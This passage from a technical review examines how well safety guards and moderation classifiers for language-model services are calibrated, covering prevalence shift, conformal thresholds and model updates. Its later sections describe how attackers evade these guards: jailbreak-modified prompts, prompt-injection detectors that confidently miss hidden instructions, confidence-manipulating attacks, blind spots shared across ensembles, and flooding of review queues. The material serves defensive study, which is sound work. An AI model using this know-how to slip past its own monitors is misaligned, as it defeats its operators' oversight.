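|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples from one moderator | 0.64 |
| Entropy of the five votes | 0.66 |
| Difference between the five written justifications | 0.68 |
| Votes and justifications combined | 0.72 |

The combined signal gives the highest rank to cases where the moderators gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. When all five moderators had identical instructions, it did no better than comparing the justifications alone. The moderators split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 comments, so sending every split vote to review would have overwhelmed most review teams. Wawer and Chudziak did not repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

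Yadav showed that a signal can identify contested comments without helping to prevent serious errors. The cheap classifier answered ten questions about each of 142,658 comments, including one on overall toxicity and six on particular kinds, such as threats and insults. The average entropy of the six narrower answers identified the comments that divided annotators (AUROC 0.75), but the classifier's confidence in the overall answer did not (0.46). On hate speech from another platform, the AUROC for average entropy fell to 0.52.

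Yadav then assigned a penalty of 5 to a missed toxic comment, 1 to a wrongful removal and 0.5 to a review. The area under the resulting cost curve (lower is better) was 0.504 when Yadav selected cases for review using the classifier's own confidence, 0.542 using the six answers and 0.546 at random. When annotators are evenly divided, removing the comment has an expected penalty of 0.5, the same as a review, so reviewing it doesn't reduce the expected penalty.

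The classifier's confidence did well partly by coincidence, because its miscalibration happened to put scores of 0.5 near the best threshold for those costs. With calibrated scores, Yadav recommends reviewing the cases with the highest expected cost of an automatic decision:

$$\min\bigl(C_{\text{miss}}\,p,\; C_{\text{block}}\,(1-p)\bigr)$$

### Cost per message

Running five adapters or five guards takes about five times the computation of running one, unless the adapters sit only in the last layer and share the rest of the pass. Wawer and Chudziak's panel needs five written answers per comment, and their repeated-sampling baselines need ten. Yadav's ten questions fit into a single call that costs $0.000025, or $2.50 a day for the 100,000 messages handled by the service in the first section. Yadav puts the price of frontier reasoning models at 10 to 1,000 times that, so a panel of five such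 models could cost between $125 and $12,500 a day.

Running the panel only on messages that a first guard scores as uncertain would save most of that money, but a saturated guard scores few messages as uncertain. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested a pipeline in which a simple word-based classifier passes uncertain prompts to a neural network. The word-based classifier confidently labeled 72% of attacks from sources outside its training data as harmless, so those attacks never reached the network.

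A cheap classifier may be better used alongside the main guard on every message. Majhi and colleagues' word-based classifier costs 1/45 as much per request as the cheapest fine-tuned transformer they tested. On familiar kinds of prompt, its errors and those of a small neural network overlapped by only 23%, so disagreement between two such different designs could expose many mistakes that either would make with full confidence.

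## Do the fixes hold when the traffic changes?

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both fit a number to past labelled messages. Whether that number still works depends on what has changed since the operator fitted it.

| What changes | What stays the same | Example | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What harmful and harmless messages look like | Harm rises from 1% to 5% of traffic | The new share of harmful messages |
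| Inputs | The right label for any given message | The service opens in a new country | New messages, sometimes with labels |
| Policy | The messages | The operator bans jokes it used to allow | Labels under the new policy |

Statisticians call these label shift, covariate shift and concept shift. Real changes often mix them, since a new country can bring new slang, a different share of abuse and different laws.

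A policy change is the hardest to detect because the messages and their scores stay the same, so no statistic from unlabelled traffic can reveal it. Refitting thresholds on new labels helps only partly, as Ding and colleagues found when they moved the line between safe and unsafe.

An outdated threshold can also create extra work instead of extra errors. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a guard that decides a case itself only if its confidence exceeds a threshold tuned on development data. The test cases came from agent settings and policies the guard had not seen. A version trained without the paper's calibration loss had a high F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer cases, so reviewers would get many more.

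### Correcting for prevalence

In the earlier benchmark example, a calibrated 0.9 became about 0.08 when harm fell from half of messages to 1%. In log-odds, the correction is a single addition. Bayes' rule splits the log-odds of harm into the evidence in the message and the log-odds of harm in general, and only the general part changes with prevalence. If π is the old share of harmful messages and π′ the new one, then

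$$z' = z + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The last term is 0 for a balanced benchmark, and the middle term is −4.6 if 1% of traffic is harmful. A score of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.2, so the corrected log-odds are −2.4.

| Calibrated score, half of messages harmful | Corrected score, 1% harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 |

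A review band from 0.10 to 0.90 on real traffic therefore corresponds to benchmark scores from 0.917 to 0.9989, where saturated scores cluster.

The operator has to calibrate before correcting for prevalence. If a guard that needs a temperature of 6 gives a raw log-odds of 15, dividing by 6 and then subtracting the prevalence correction of 4.6 gives a score of 0.11, while subtracting first gives 0.85. Without temperature scaling, the score would still be above 0.9999 after the correction.

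The correction is valid only if the scores of harmful messages have the same distribution as before, and the scores of harmless messages do too. Benchmarks often break this condition because many of their harmless prompts were chosen for sounding dangerous, whereas most harmless messages in ordinary traffic are clearly harmless. A high score is then stronger evidence of harm in real traffic than the benchmark suggests, and the correction is too large.

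The operator also has to know the new prevalence. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a method by Lipton and colleagues that detects and corrects a prevalence shift using a classifier's outputs on unlabelled data. For a guard with two verdicts, the idea comes down to one equation. If the guard flags a share q of the traffic, catches a share TPR of harmful messages and wrongly flags a share FPR of harmless ones, then

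$$\pi' = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

When harm is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can badly distort this estimate. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a guard that catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones will flag 5.85% of all messages. If its false-positive rate has risen unnoticed to 6%, it will flag 6.84%, and the formula will give a prevalence of 2.2% instead of 1%. Labelling 1,000 random messages is slower but safer. About 10 of them would be harmful, give or take 3.

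### One temperature for all traffic

Temperature scaling matches the guard's average confidence to its accuracy on the calibration data. Suppose every verdict has log-odds of 12 or −12 and 90% of the verdicts are right. A temperature of 5.5 then gives a confidence of 0.90. If unfamiliar messages lower the accuracy to 75%, the scaled confidence is still 0.90, so the drop can't be detected from the scores. Matching the new accuracy would require a temperature of 10.9.

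Ovadia, Nado and colleagues ran the classic test of this problem in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They fitted temperatures on ordinary validation data, then made the test data increasingly different from it. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling kept ECE low under mild distortion, but ECE rose sharply under stronger distortion. Scaling was still much better than no correction. Ensembles of ten separately trained networks did better than scaling under strong distortion, and ensembles of five gave most of that benefit.

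In the task closest to moderation, Ovadia and colleagues used two-class models to predict whether people would click on an advertisement. They simulated change by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. Temperature scaling gave a worse Brier score than leaving the probabilities alone. Ensembles had the best Brier score at most levels of change, but run-time dropout did better once more than 60% of the categories were random. In another test, networks were trained on newsgroup posts about ten topics and then tested on posts about ten others. Uncertainty on the new topics clearly rose with an ensemble but hardly rose with temperature scaling.

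These were small networks by current standards, and the text model was a single recurrent layer with 32 units. The 2021 study of modern networks later found that some newer image models lose calibration only slowly on unfamiliar data. Ensembles also don't always do better than single models in moderation. When Kivlichan and colleagues moved from Wikipedia comments to news comments, the uncertainty scores from an ensemble of ten BERT models were slightly worse at ranking errors than those from a single BERT.

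*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026) adjusts the confidence of a network that predicts safety from images, using a correction that depends on how unusual each image looks. Standard calibrators lowered expected calibration error (ECE) but got worse on altered images, such as dark or blurred ones. Adding measures of how far an image departed from normal gave the lowest calibration error in every test condition. A guard would need a comparable measure for text, which its own saturated score can't supply.

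### Borrowed temperatures and corrections without labels

An operator with no labelled traffic could fit a temperature on a public dataset. Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied them to other datasets. The table compares the resulting ECE on WildGuardMix prompts with the earlier results from 100 in-domain prompts.

| Guard | Uncorrected | Borrowed temperature | In-domain temperature |
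|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.6% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.8% | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20.5% | 20.4% | 16.4% |

Fitting the correction on 100 labels from the relevant traffic worked far better than fitting it on 450 from elsewhere. On WildGuardMix responses, temperatures fitted on other data left Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3 slightly worse calibrated than no correction did.

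Liu and colleagues' averages over seven prompt datasets overstate the benefit of borrowed temperatures, because they include XSTest itself. Llama Guard's average ECE fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, but most of that drop came from XSTest, where ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. The average over the other six datasets fell only from 29.8% to 29.1%. With XSTest excluded, borrowed temperatures lowered average ECE for three of the six guards and raised it for the other three, and every change was one percentage point or less.

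Two other methods need no labels. Contextual calibration corrects for the verdict a guard gives to a blank input, so it needs no traffic either. Batch calibration divides the probability of each label by its average over a batch of unlabelled messages. The table shows average ECE without correction and with each of these methods.

| Guard | Prompts, % | Responses, % |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 / 25.8 / 29.1 | 22.7 / 19.1 / 20.5 |
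| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 / 20.0 / 24.1 | 23.2 / 30.2 / 23.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 / 15.4 / 21.3 | 24.0 / 30.6 / 23.7 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7 / 21.7 / 29.5 | 26.1 / 19.0 / 23.3 |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0 / 21.8 / 28.7 | 19.4 / 20.0 / 22.1 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 / 24.1 / 21.3 | 18.8 / 20.8 / 18.6 |

On prompts, contextual calibration improved every guard except WildGuard. On responses, it made seven of the nine guards worse and raised MD-Judge's ECE from 11.4% to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues think that a blank input is a poor guide to a guard's bias when the real input is a long exchange.

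Batch calibration made all six guards worse on prompts. The researchers suspect the cause is the uneven mix of labels in the datasets, and the arithmetic supports this. If 1% of traffic is harmful, a calibrated guard's average unsafe score is 0.01 and its average safe score is 0.99. Batch calibration divides each score by its average, which multiplies the odds of harm by 99, so a message that scored 0.01 now scores 0.50. Because the method treats the rarity of harm as a bias in the guard, it adds back the same 4.6 in log-odds that the prevalence correction subtracts.

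### How far a conformal guarantee can slip

Conformal prediction promises an error rate, so it should be possible to say how badly a change in traffic can break the promise. Let P be the distribution of scores for old harmless messages and Q the distribution for new ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any set of scores A:

$$d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

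Once the operator has set a threshold, the scores that lead to automatic blocking form one such set. The share of new harmless messages in it can exceed the share of old ones by at most the distance. This holds for every threshold that the calibration messages might produce, so it also holds on average over calibration sets. Since the average for old messages is at most the target α,

$$P(\text{new harmless message blocked}) \le \alpha + d_{\text{TV}}(P,Q)$$

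Even a small distance matters when the target is small. With a 1% target and a distance of 0.05, the service with 99,000 harmless messages a day could wrongly block 5,940 of them instead of 990.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) gives this bound for two distributions and notes that estimating the distance between them is impractical without knowing their densities. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a more general version in which each calibration case has its own weight. An operator who expects gradual change can give old messages less weight, which limits the loss if recent messages resemble the new ones more.

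The bound can be very pessimistic. Suppose all old scores end in an even digit and all new ones in an odd digit, but the two sets are otherwise distributed the same way. Their total variation distance is 1, although any threshold would block nearly the same share of each. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation distance with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves, which is often much smaller. In the cross-source email tests by Bista and colleagues, a classifier could identify the source almost perfectly, but the worst false-positive rate was only 2.1%.

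### Thresholds after a model update

The scores can shift even if the messages stay the same. Shire and Kim studied probes that read a language model's internal activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with an updated version without changing the probe or threshold.

The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version raised the rate from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the service with 99,000 harmless messages a day, that would mean about 15,000 false alarms instead of 1,000. But the AUROC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones fell by only 0.0058 in that case, and no other comparison showed a larger change in AUROC.

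The opposite failure is harder for an operator to notice, because a smaller queue and fewer complaints would look like an improvement. When Mistral's chat model went from version 0.1 to 0.2, the share of harmful prompts above the threshold fell from 73.8% to 36.5%. Most of the increases in false positives came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model. Shire and Kim fed prompts to those chat models without the usual chat format, so the updates themselves may account for only part of those increases.

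In most cases, the mean and spread of the harmless prompts' scores explained the new false-positive rate. In 63 comparisons with predictions registered in advance, a model using both predicted the observed change to within a factor of 1.5 90.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the mean alone. Unlike temperature scaling, Platt scaling can correct a shift in the mean.

The simplest repair is to score the stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set the threshold again. This brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim tested it. It needs no new labels, because a prompt that was harmless before the update is still harmless, but rescoring stored prompts can't detect a change in the traffic.

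Using live traffic as the reference brings back the prevalence problem. One fix kept the flagged share of all traffic constant. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of traffic, they made up most of the flagged prompts. The false-positive rate fell to 12% to 31% of its target, and the probes caught only 21% to 32% of harmful prompts.

### Weighting the calibration messages

If the inputs have changed but each message would still get the same label, weighting can restore the conformal guarantee. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, count each calibration case in proportion to how much more common its kind has become:

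$$w(x) = \frac{\text{density of } x \text{ in new traffic}}{\text{density of } x \text{ in old traffic}}$$

The p-value for a harmless message then becomes

$$p(x) = \frac{w(x) + \sum_{i:\,s_i \ge s(x)} w(x_i)}{w(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

If all weights are 1, this is the ordinary formula. Suppose 900 of 1,000 harmless calibration messages are in English and 100 are in other languages, and new traffic is split evenly between the two groups. Each English message then gets a weight of 0.56, and each message in another language gets a weight of 5. If harmless messages in other languages tend to score higher, the blocking threshold rises. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the general effect, in which the threshold moves towards the scores of inputs that have become more common.

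Weighting costs precision. Tibshirani and colleagues use a standard formula for the effective size of the weighted sample:

$$\hat n = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

In the language example, the thresholds vary about as much as if the operator had only 360 calibration messages. Rare kinds of message with very large weights can weaken the guarantees further. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example where the largest weight is 21, so any bound that scales with that weight is as loose as if the calibration set were 21 times smaller. The paper develops tighter guarantees for such cases.

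Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings. They aimed for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. After they changed the mix of inputs, ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. The test used the true weights, which an operator would have to estimate.

One way to estimate the weights is to train a classifier to tell new messages from old ones and use its odds. This takes many messages but no new verdicts from reviewers. *KMM-CP* (2026) sets out the further condition that new inputs must fall where calibration data exist. If the calibration set has no messages in Tamil, no weighting can make it represent Tamil. With the true weights, a Tamil message would get an infinite weight and a p-value of 1 for both labels, which would send it to review. But an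 estimated weight is finite, so the system might block or allow the message without a valid guarantee.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* explains that weights can also correct for a change in the share of messages that are harmful, but thresholds set separately for harmful and harmless messages don't need this correction. Weights also can't separate tied scores.

### Adjusting the target after each error

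Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, take a different approach that assumes nothing about how the traffic changes. The system keeps a working error target α_t and updates it after every decision:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the real target, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the set of labels the method kept left out the true label, and 0 otherwise. Each error makes the system more cautious, and each correct set makes it slightly less cautious.

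The working target can't drift far. Below 0 the method keeps every label, so it can't err and the target rises. Above 1 it keeps no labels, so it always errs and the target falls. Because the updates add up to a bounded amount, the average error over T decisions must approach the real target:

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

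Gibbs and Candès tested adaptive conformal intervals on stock-market volatility with γ = 0.005 and a 10% error target. The adaptive intervals kept the error rate near the target, while ordinary ones failed badly for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. But the true volatility can be observed every day, whereas a moderation service learns the true label only if someone checks.

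The review queue does not provide the necessary feedback. Most messages go there because the method kept both labels, and a set with both labels always includes the correct one. The errors are among the automatic decisions, so reviewers have to audit a random sample of those. If the operator counted unaudited decisions as correct, the working target would keep rising, the system would send fewer messages to review, and more errors would go unseen.

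The method also needs a lot of audits. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, the bound is about 199/T, so it takes nearly 20,000 audited decisions to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. That is ten days' work for the ten reviewers in the first section, with no time left for the queue. A separate limit on missed harm would need nearly 20,000 harmful messages. At 1% prevalence, a random audit of 2,000 messages a day would take almost three years to find that many. These are worst-case figures, and real convergence can be much faster.

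A step of 0.005 is also large for such a low target. Three errors in quick succession would push the working target from 0.01 to below 0, and every message would go to review until about 97 correct sets had brought it back to 0. Ties make the swings worse because, if many messages share the top score, the system can meet its average by blocking all of them for a while and then none.

### CorrectGuard's thirteen held-out datasets

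Some operators can't label any of their traffic because privacy rules or contracts prevent staff from reading it. Faulkner and colleagues designed CorrectGuard for them. It trains a second model to judge the guard's verdicts, using only labelled public data. That data comes from 13 datasets, each held out in turn, with at most 6,000 items from each. They cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection, attempts to extract information and harmless prompts.

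They compared three kinds of second model. GPT-5.4, prompted with examples, returned only a verdict. Three smaller language models, fine-tuned for the task and with 7 to 14 billion parameters, returned probabilities. Two small neural networks took numerical representations of the text as input, and one of them used a noisy binary version that protects privacy.

The table gives results for the fine-tuned Phi-4, the strongest of the probability models overall. AUROC is an average over the held-out datasets that contained both correct and wrong verdicts.

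| Guard | Guard's error rate | Phi-4's ECE | Phi-4's AUROC | Lowest AUROC of the five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 30.7% | 0.206 | 0.781 | 0.663 |
| Granite Guardian | 41.7% | 0.230 | 0.766 | 0.566 |
| Qwen3Guard | 32.1% | 0.216 | 0.732 | 0.554 |

The lowest ECE any model reached for any guard was 0.206, so the models' probabilities were off by at least 20 points on average on unfamiliar data. An operator who used them to estimate a guard's overall accuracy could be badly misled. The rankings were more useful, with AURC falling from 0.33–0.44 to 0.17–0.22. With a 10% limit on the error rate among automatic decisions, the best rankings kept 23.8% to 36.1% of verdicts automatic, rising to 37.5% to 52.0% with a 15% limit. At the 10% limit, the privacy-protecting version kept 14.4% automatic for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and less than 2% for the other two guards.

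The AURC figures may overstate how well the models rank verdicts on a single kind of traffic. Faulkner and colleagues pooled all 13 datasets to compute them, so a model could improve its score by identifying the datasets on which the guard makes few errors. The AUROC figures avoid this because they compare verdicts within each dataset. An operator without labels also can't tell which threshold gives a 10% error rate, since the probabilities are unreliable.

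Faulkner and colleagues also set aside a quarter of the fine-tuned models' training data to fit temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression, then applied each fit unchanged to the held-out dataset. But they report ECE only for the raw probabilities, so it is still unclear whether recalibrating on twelve datasets helps on a thirteenth. Liu and colleagues' results with borrowed temperatures give little reason to expect much improvement.

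### Does ranking survive better than calibration?

CorrectGuard's rankings remained useful while its probabilities were far off, and the probes in Shire and Kim's tests kept their AUROC while their false-positive rates multiplied. *Safety Reconstructed* also found that Qwen3Guard ranked prompts well on held-out benchmarks despite poor calibration. This pattern is to be expected, since adding 3 to every log-odds, for example, ruins the calibration and moves messages across every threshold but leaves their order intact.

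The pattern has exceptions. In the vision study, the network's AUROC fell from 0.944 on normal images to 0.676 on dark ones and to between 0.756 and 0.774 under the three other changes. The advertising models that Ovadia and colleagues tested also ranked clicks worse as the data changed. Shire and Kim cite an experiment by Sahoo and colleagues in which simulated drift reduced a toxicity classifier's AUROC to chance while its confidence stayed high. Ranking holds when a change moves all the scores in roughly the same way, but fails when the change removes information the classifier relied on, as darkness does for a camera.

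AUROC can also stay stable while detection gets worse among the highest-scoring prompts, where automatic blocking takes place. After the Mistral update with the largest rise in false positives, Shire and Kim reset the threshold to give a 1% false-positive rate. The probe then caught 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% before the update. On a second dataset, its catch rate fell from 71.3% to 62.6%, although AUROC dropped by only 0.0039. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, and most of those pairs don't involve the highest-scoring 1% of harmless prompts, which determine the threshold.

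The order of a review queue sorted by uncertainty is even more fragile. As with Platt scaling, adding a constant to every log-odds changes which messages are closest to 0.5. If the constant is 3, the queue will fill with messages that used to be fairly clear cases of "safe".

A guard can rank messages perfectly within each group and still rank them badly when the groups are mixed. Suppose it gives harmful English messages log-odds of 5 and harmless ones 0, but gives harmful Tamil messages 11 and harmless ones 6. It separates the two classes perfectly in each language, but in a combined queue every harmless Tamil message ranks above every harmful English one. Separate thresholds for each language would solve this, provided the operator has labelled messages in both.

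## Do the fixes hold against people trying to evade the classifier?

A person trying to evade a guard looks for its mistakes and can reuse any they find, whereas ordinary changes in traffic have nothing to do with where the guard makes mistakes. A guard that misses 1% of harmful messages in past traffic could therefore miss nearly everything one attacker sends. An attacker who knows of no weakness can still try many wordings. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 63%.

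Evasion undermines any method that learns from past cases. A conformal threshold limits the average error on messages like those it was calibrated on, but an attacker can send only the kind of messages the guard gets wrong. The total variation distance between old and new scores can then be close to 1, and the bound in the previous section allows any error rate. Gibbs and Candès's adaptive method controls the long-run average error rate even against an attacker. But a 1% limit on all errors allows 1,000 errors a day in 100,000 messages. The example service receives 1,000 harmful messages a day, so the guard could get all of them wrong and still meet the limit.

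An attacker can bypass the middle band with a harmful message that gets a confident "safe" score, or flood it with harmless messages so that reviewers don't reach the harmful ones.

### Guard scores on attacked prompts

Liu and colleagues tested six guards on harmful prompts modified by various jailbreak attacks. The table compares the guards' ECE on these prompts with their ECE on plain harmful prompts from another part of the same benchmark, HarmBench. The last two columns show how two corrections affected the results on the attacked prompts.

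| Guard | Plain prompts | Attacked prompts | After temperature scaling | After contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 50.5% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 59.4% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |
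| Average | 37.2% | 50.8% | 49.1% | 43.9% |

(The averages here cover all six guards. Liu and colleagues' printed averages for attacked prompts, 54.0% before temperature scaling and 52.1% after it, leave out WildGuard.)

The attacks worsened calibration most in the guards that were best calibrated on plain prompts. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had an ECE below 10% on plain prompts and several times that on attacked ones. The original Llama Guard was already so poorly calibrated on plain prompts that the attacks hardly changed its ECE.

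Temperature scaling lowered the average by less than two points. The temperatures again came from XSTest, which contains no such attacks, but better data would not have solved the problem, because a temperature above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. On harmful prompts, this raises the scores of missed prompts and lowers the scores of caught ones, so the two effects partly cancel out. Contextual calibration looks better mainly because it shifts most of these guards towards "unsafe", as it did on the plain prompts.

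WildGuard's result is less alarming than its ECE suggests. Its F1 on the attacked prompts was 92.8%, which means it missed about 13% of them if all were harmful. Even if it was fully confident in every miss, those errors would account for only 13 of the 34.9 points of ECE. The rest must come from prompts that WildGuard flagged correctly but with an average confidence of at most 0.75. At least a third of those flags must therefore have scored below 0.90, so a review band from 0.10 to 0.90 would have sent them to a person.

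The same six guards were better calibrated on the chatbots' responses to these prompts, with an average ECE of 20.5%, against 50.8% on the prompts themselves. Liu and colleagues suspect that attacks change prompts more than they change responses. A harmful answer may well look harmful however strangely the user asked for it. The comparison is uneven, though, because the responses include harmless ones, such as refusals.

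Temperature scaling cut the average ECE on responses from 20.3% to 18.1% across all nine guards that can judge them. (Liu and colleagues report 17.1%, which does not match their results for the individual guards.) Llama Guard 3 improved from 20.8% to 8.8%, but three guards got worse, including MD-Judge, which went from 12.9% to 17.2%.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) studied a different kind of attack and found misses that no ordinary review band would catch. Biswas tested three detectors of prompt injection, two from Meta and one from ProtectAI. He set each threshold so that the detector flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then kept it fixed for other kinds of attack. The share of missed attacks ranged from 1% to 97%, but the average confidence in "safe" on those misses was always between 0.99 and 1.00. At most about one miss in ten could therefore have had an attack score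 above 0.10. When Biswas ran the hidden instructions on two live language models, the detectors had missed most of the ones that worked.

The usual calibration check, expected calibration error (ECE), didn't reveal this. On 60 attacks mixed with 778 harmless documents, one of Meta's detectors had an ECE of 0.062 overall and 0.907 on the attacks alone. Biswas proves that m confidently missed attacks among N cases can add at most m/N to the overall ECE.

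### Attacks on confidence

Some attacks change a classifier's confidence without changing its verdict. The review queue would then fill with the wrong cases, and an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice.

Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, studied this on image classifiers. They made small changes to each image that lowered the classifier's confidence, raised it or set it at random, while keeping the predicted label. In the most damaging version, they lowered confidence in correct predictions and raised it in wrong ones. They prove that the highest ECE this can cause is

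$$\text{ECE}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For a two-class guard that is right 90% of the time, the maximum is 0.55. At that point, every correct verdict has a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one has a confidence of 1. Reviewers would receive 90% of the traffic and find no errors in it.

The table shows how several defences performed against this attack on a network that sorts small photographs into 100 classes.

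| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 5.2% | 60.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Training on calibration attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
| Training on ordinary attacks | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Post-processing that misleads attackers | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but gave no protection under attack. Training on attacked images helped somewhat but reduced accuracy. Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for these attacks, had the lowest expected calibration error after the attack in five of their six main comparisons.

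Compression scaling works poorly for human review. It raises low confidence scores on the assumption that an accurate classifier is usually right and should usually be confident. This corrects the average confidence, but it also moves doubtful cases out of the middle band. Because it uses only the confidence score, it can't separate doubtful cases from clear ones that someone has attacked.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured what such attacks do to a system that refers uncertain cases. They tested seven ways of estimating confidence on four models that answer questions about images. The attacker could alter the image slightly but had to leave the model's answer exactly the same. Before the attack, the median AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model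 and question set. An attacker who knew which answers were correct could lower it to 0.09 or less, so wrong answers nearly always had higher confidence than correct ones. An attacker without that knowledge could still push it below 0.5 for both of the confidence estimates the team tested this on.

The confidence threshold was set to let through 10% of wrong answers on unaltered images. Under attack, the system accepted up to 84.8% of the wrong answers it had previously rejected. The average area under the risk–coverage curve rose from 0.30 to 0.80. In 8 of 12 combinations of model and question set, the accepted answers were less accurate than the full set of answers. An attack aimed directly at the confidence score used for the threshold had this effect in all 12.

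Training a more robust confidence estimate didn't help much. In one combination, the least protected version had an AUROC of 0.865 on clean images and 0.061 under attack. The most robust version reached only 0.385 under attack, and its AUROC on clean images dropped to 0.629.

These results are strong, but the conditions favored the attacker, who had full access to the answering model and could make many tiny changes to an image. Publicly released guards offer the same access, but text can't be changed as gradually. The nearest evidence for text is *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), in which language models stated their own confidence. It reports that attacks made the models notably underconfident and widened the gap between stated confidence and token probabilities. The largest changes came when the answer also changed, which suggests that attackers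 gain most when the model is already unsure.

### Attacks that transfer across an ensemble

Errors that ensemble members share matter even more when someone is looking for them. In the earlier example, five guards each err on 10% of messages. Suppose the same error rates hold for harmful messages, and an attacker tries harmful messages at random until one gets past all five guards. This takes an average of 100,000 attempts if the guards' errors are independent, 78 if messages vary in difficulty, and 25 if the guards share a blind spot.

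Biswas found that three detectors shared a blind spot of this kind. All three passed, with high confidence, hidden instructions that changed a model's behaviour but contained nothing harmful in themselves. The detectors came from two companies, and one of the two from Meta was four times the size of the other. A panel of the three would have unanimously labelled most of these attacks safe, so a rule that sends disagreements to review would have missed them.

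Attacks fitted to one model work less reliably on another. Obadinma and colleagues altered images to lower one network's confidence, then tested them on a second network with a different design. The second network's average confidence fell from 0.92 to between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the attack. When they averaged the two networks' outputs, the ensemble's confidence fell from 0.92 to between 0.64 and 0.71.

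One of these attacks must have cut the ensemble's accuracy from at least 89% to below 69%, even though its ECE rose only from 2.8% to 4.8%. ECE can never be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and the ensemble's average confidence under attack was 0.64. The attack changed many of the ensemble's labels while leaving the first network's labels intact.

Attackers can also target an ensemble directly. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes an attack that alters a model's confidence without changing its predictions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues list deep ensembles and run-time dropout among the methods the attack defeated.

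A separate model that checks the first model's answers keeps working as long as attackers can't reach it. Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested 12 pairs of answering and checking models.

| Attacker's access to the checking model | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.655 |
| None, attack aimed at the answering model | 0.571 |
| Sees verdicts only | 0.601 |
| Sees scores | 0.480 |
| Full access | 0.287 |

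Access to the scores made the attack clearly stronger, but the difference between seeing only verdicts and having no access is too small to rank the two. An operator who returns only "allowed" or "blocked" to users therefore gives attackers less useful information than one who returns a score.

Saturation offers some protection against evasion. The cases that attackers could not flip were mostly those where the checking model's score was already far from its decision boundary. In the strongest pair, the scores for these cases averaged 0.335 from the boundary, compared with 0.047 for the cases that flipped. Temperature scaling would bring all of these scores closer to 0.5 without making any easier to flip, because an attacker would still have to move the underlying log-odds by the same amount.

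### Flooding the review queue

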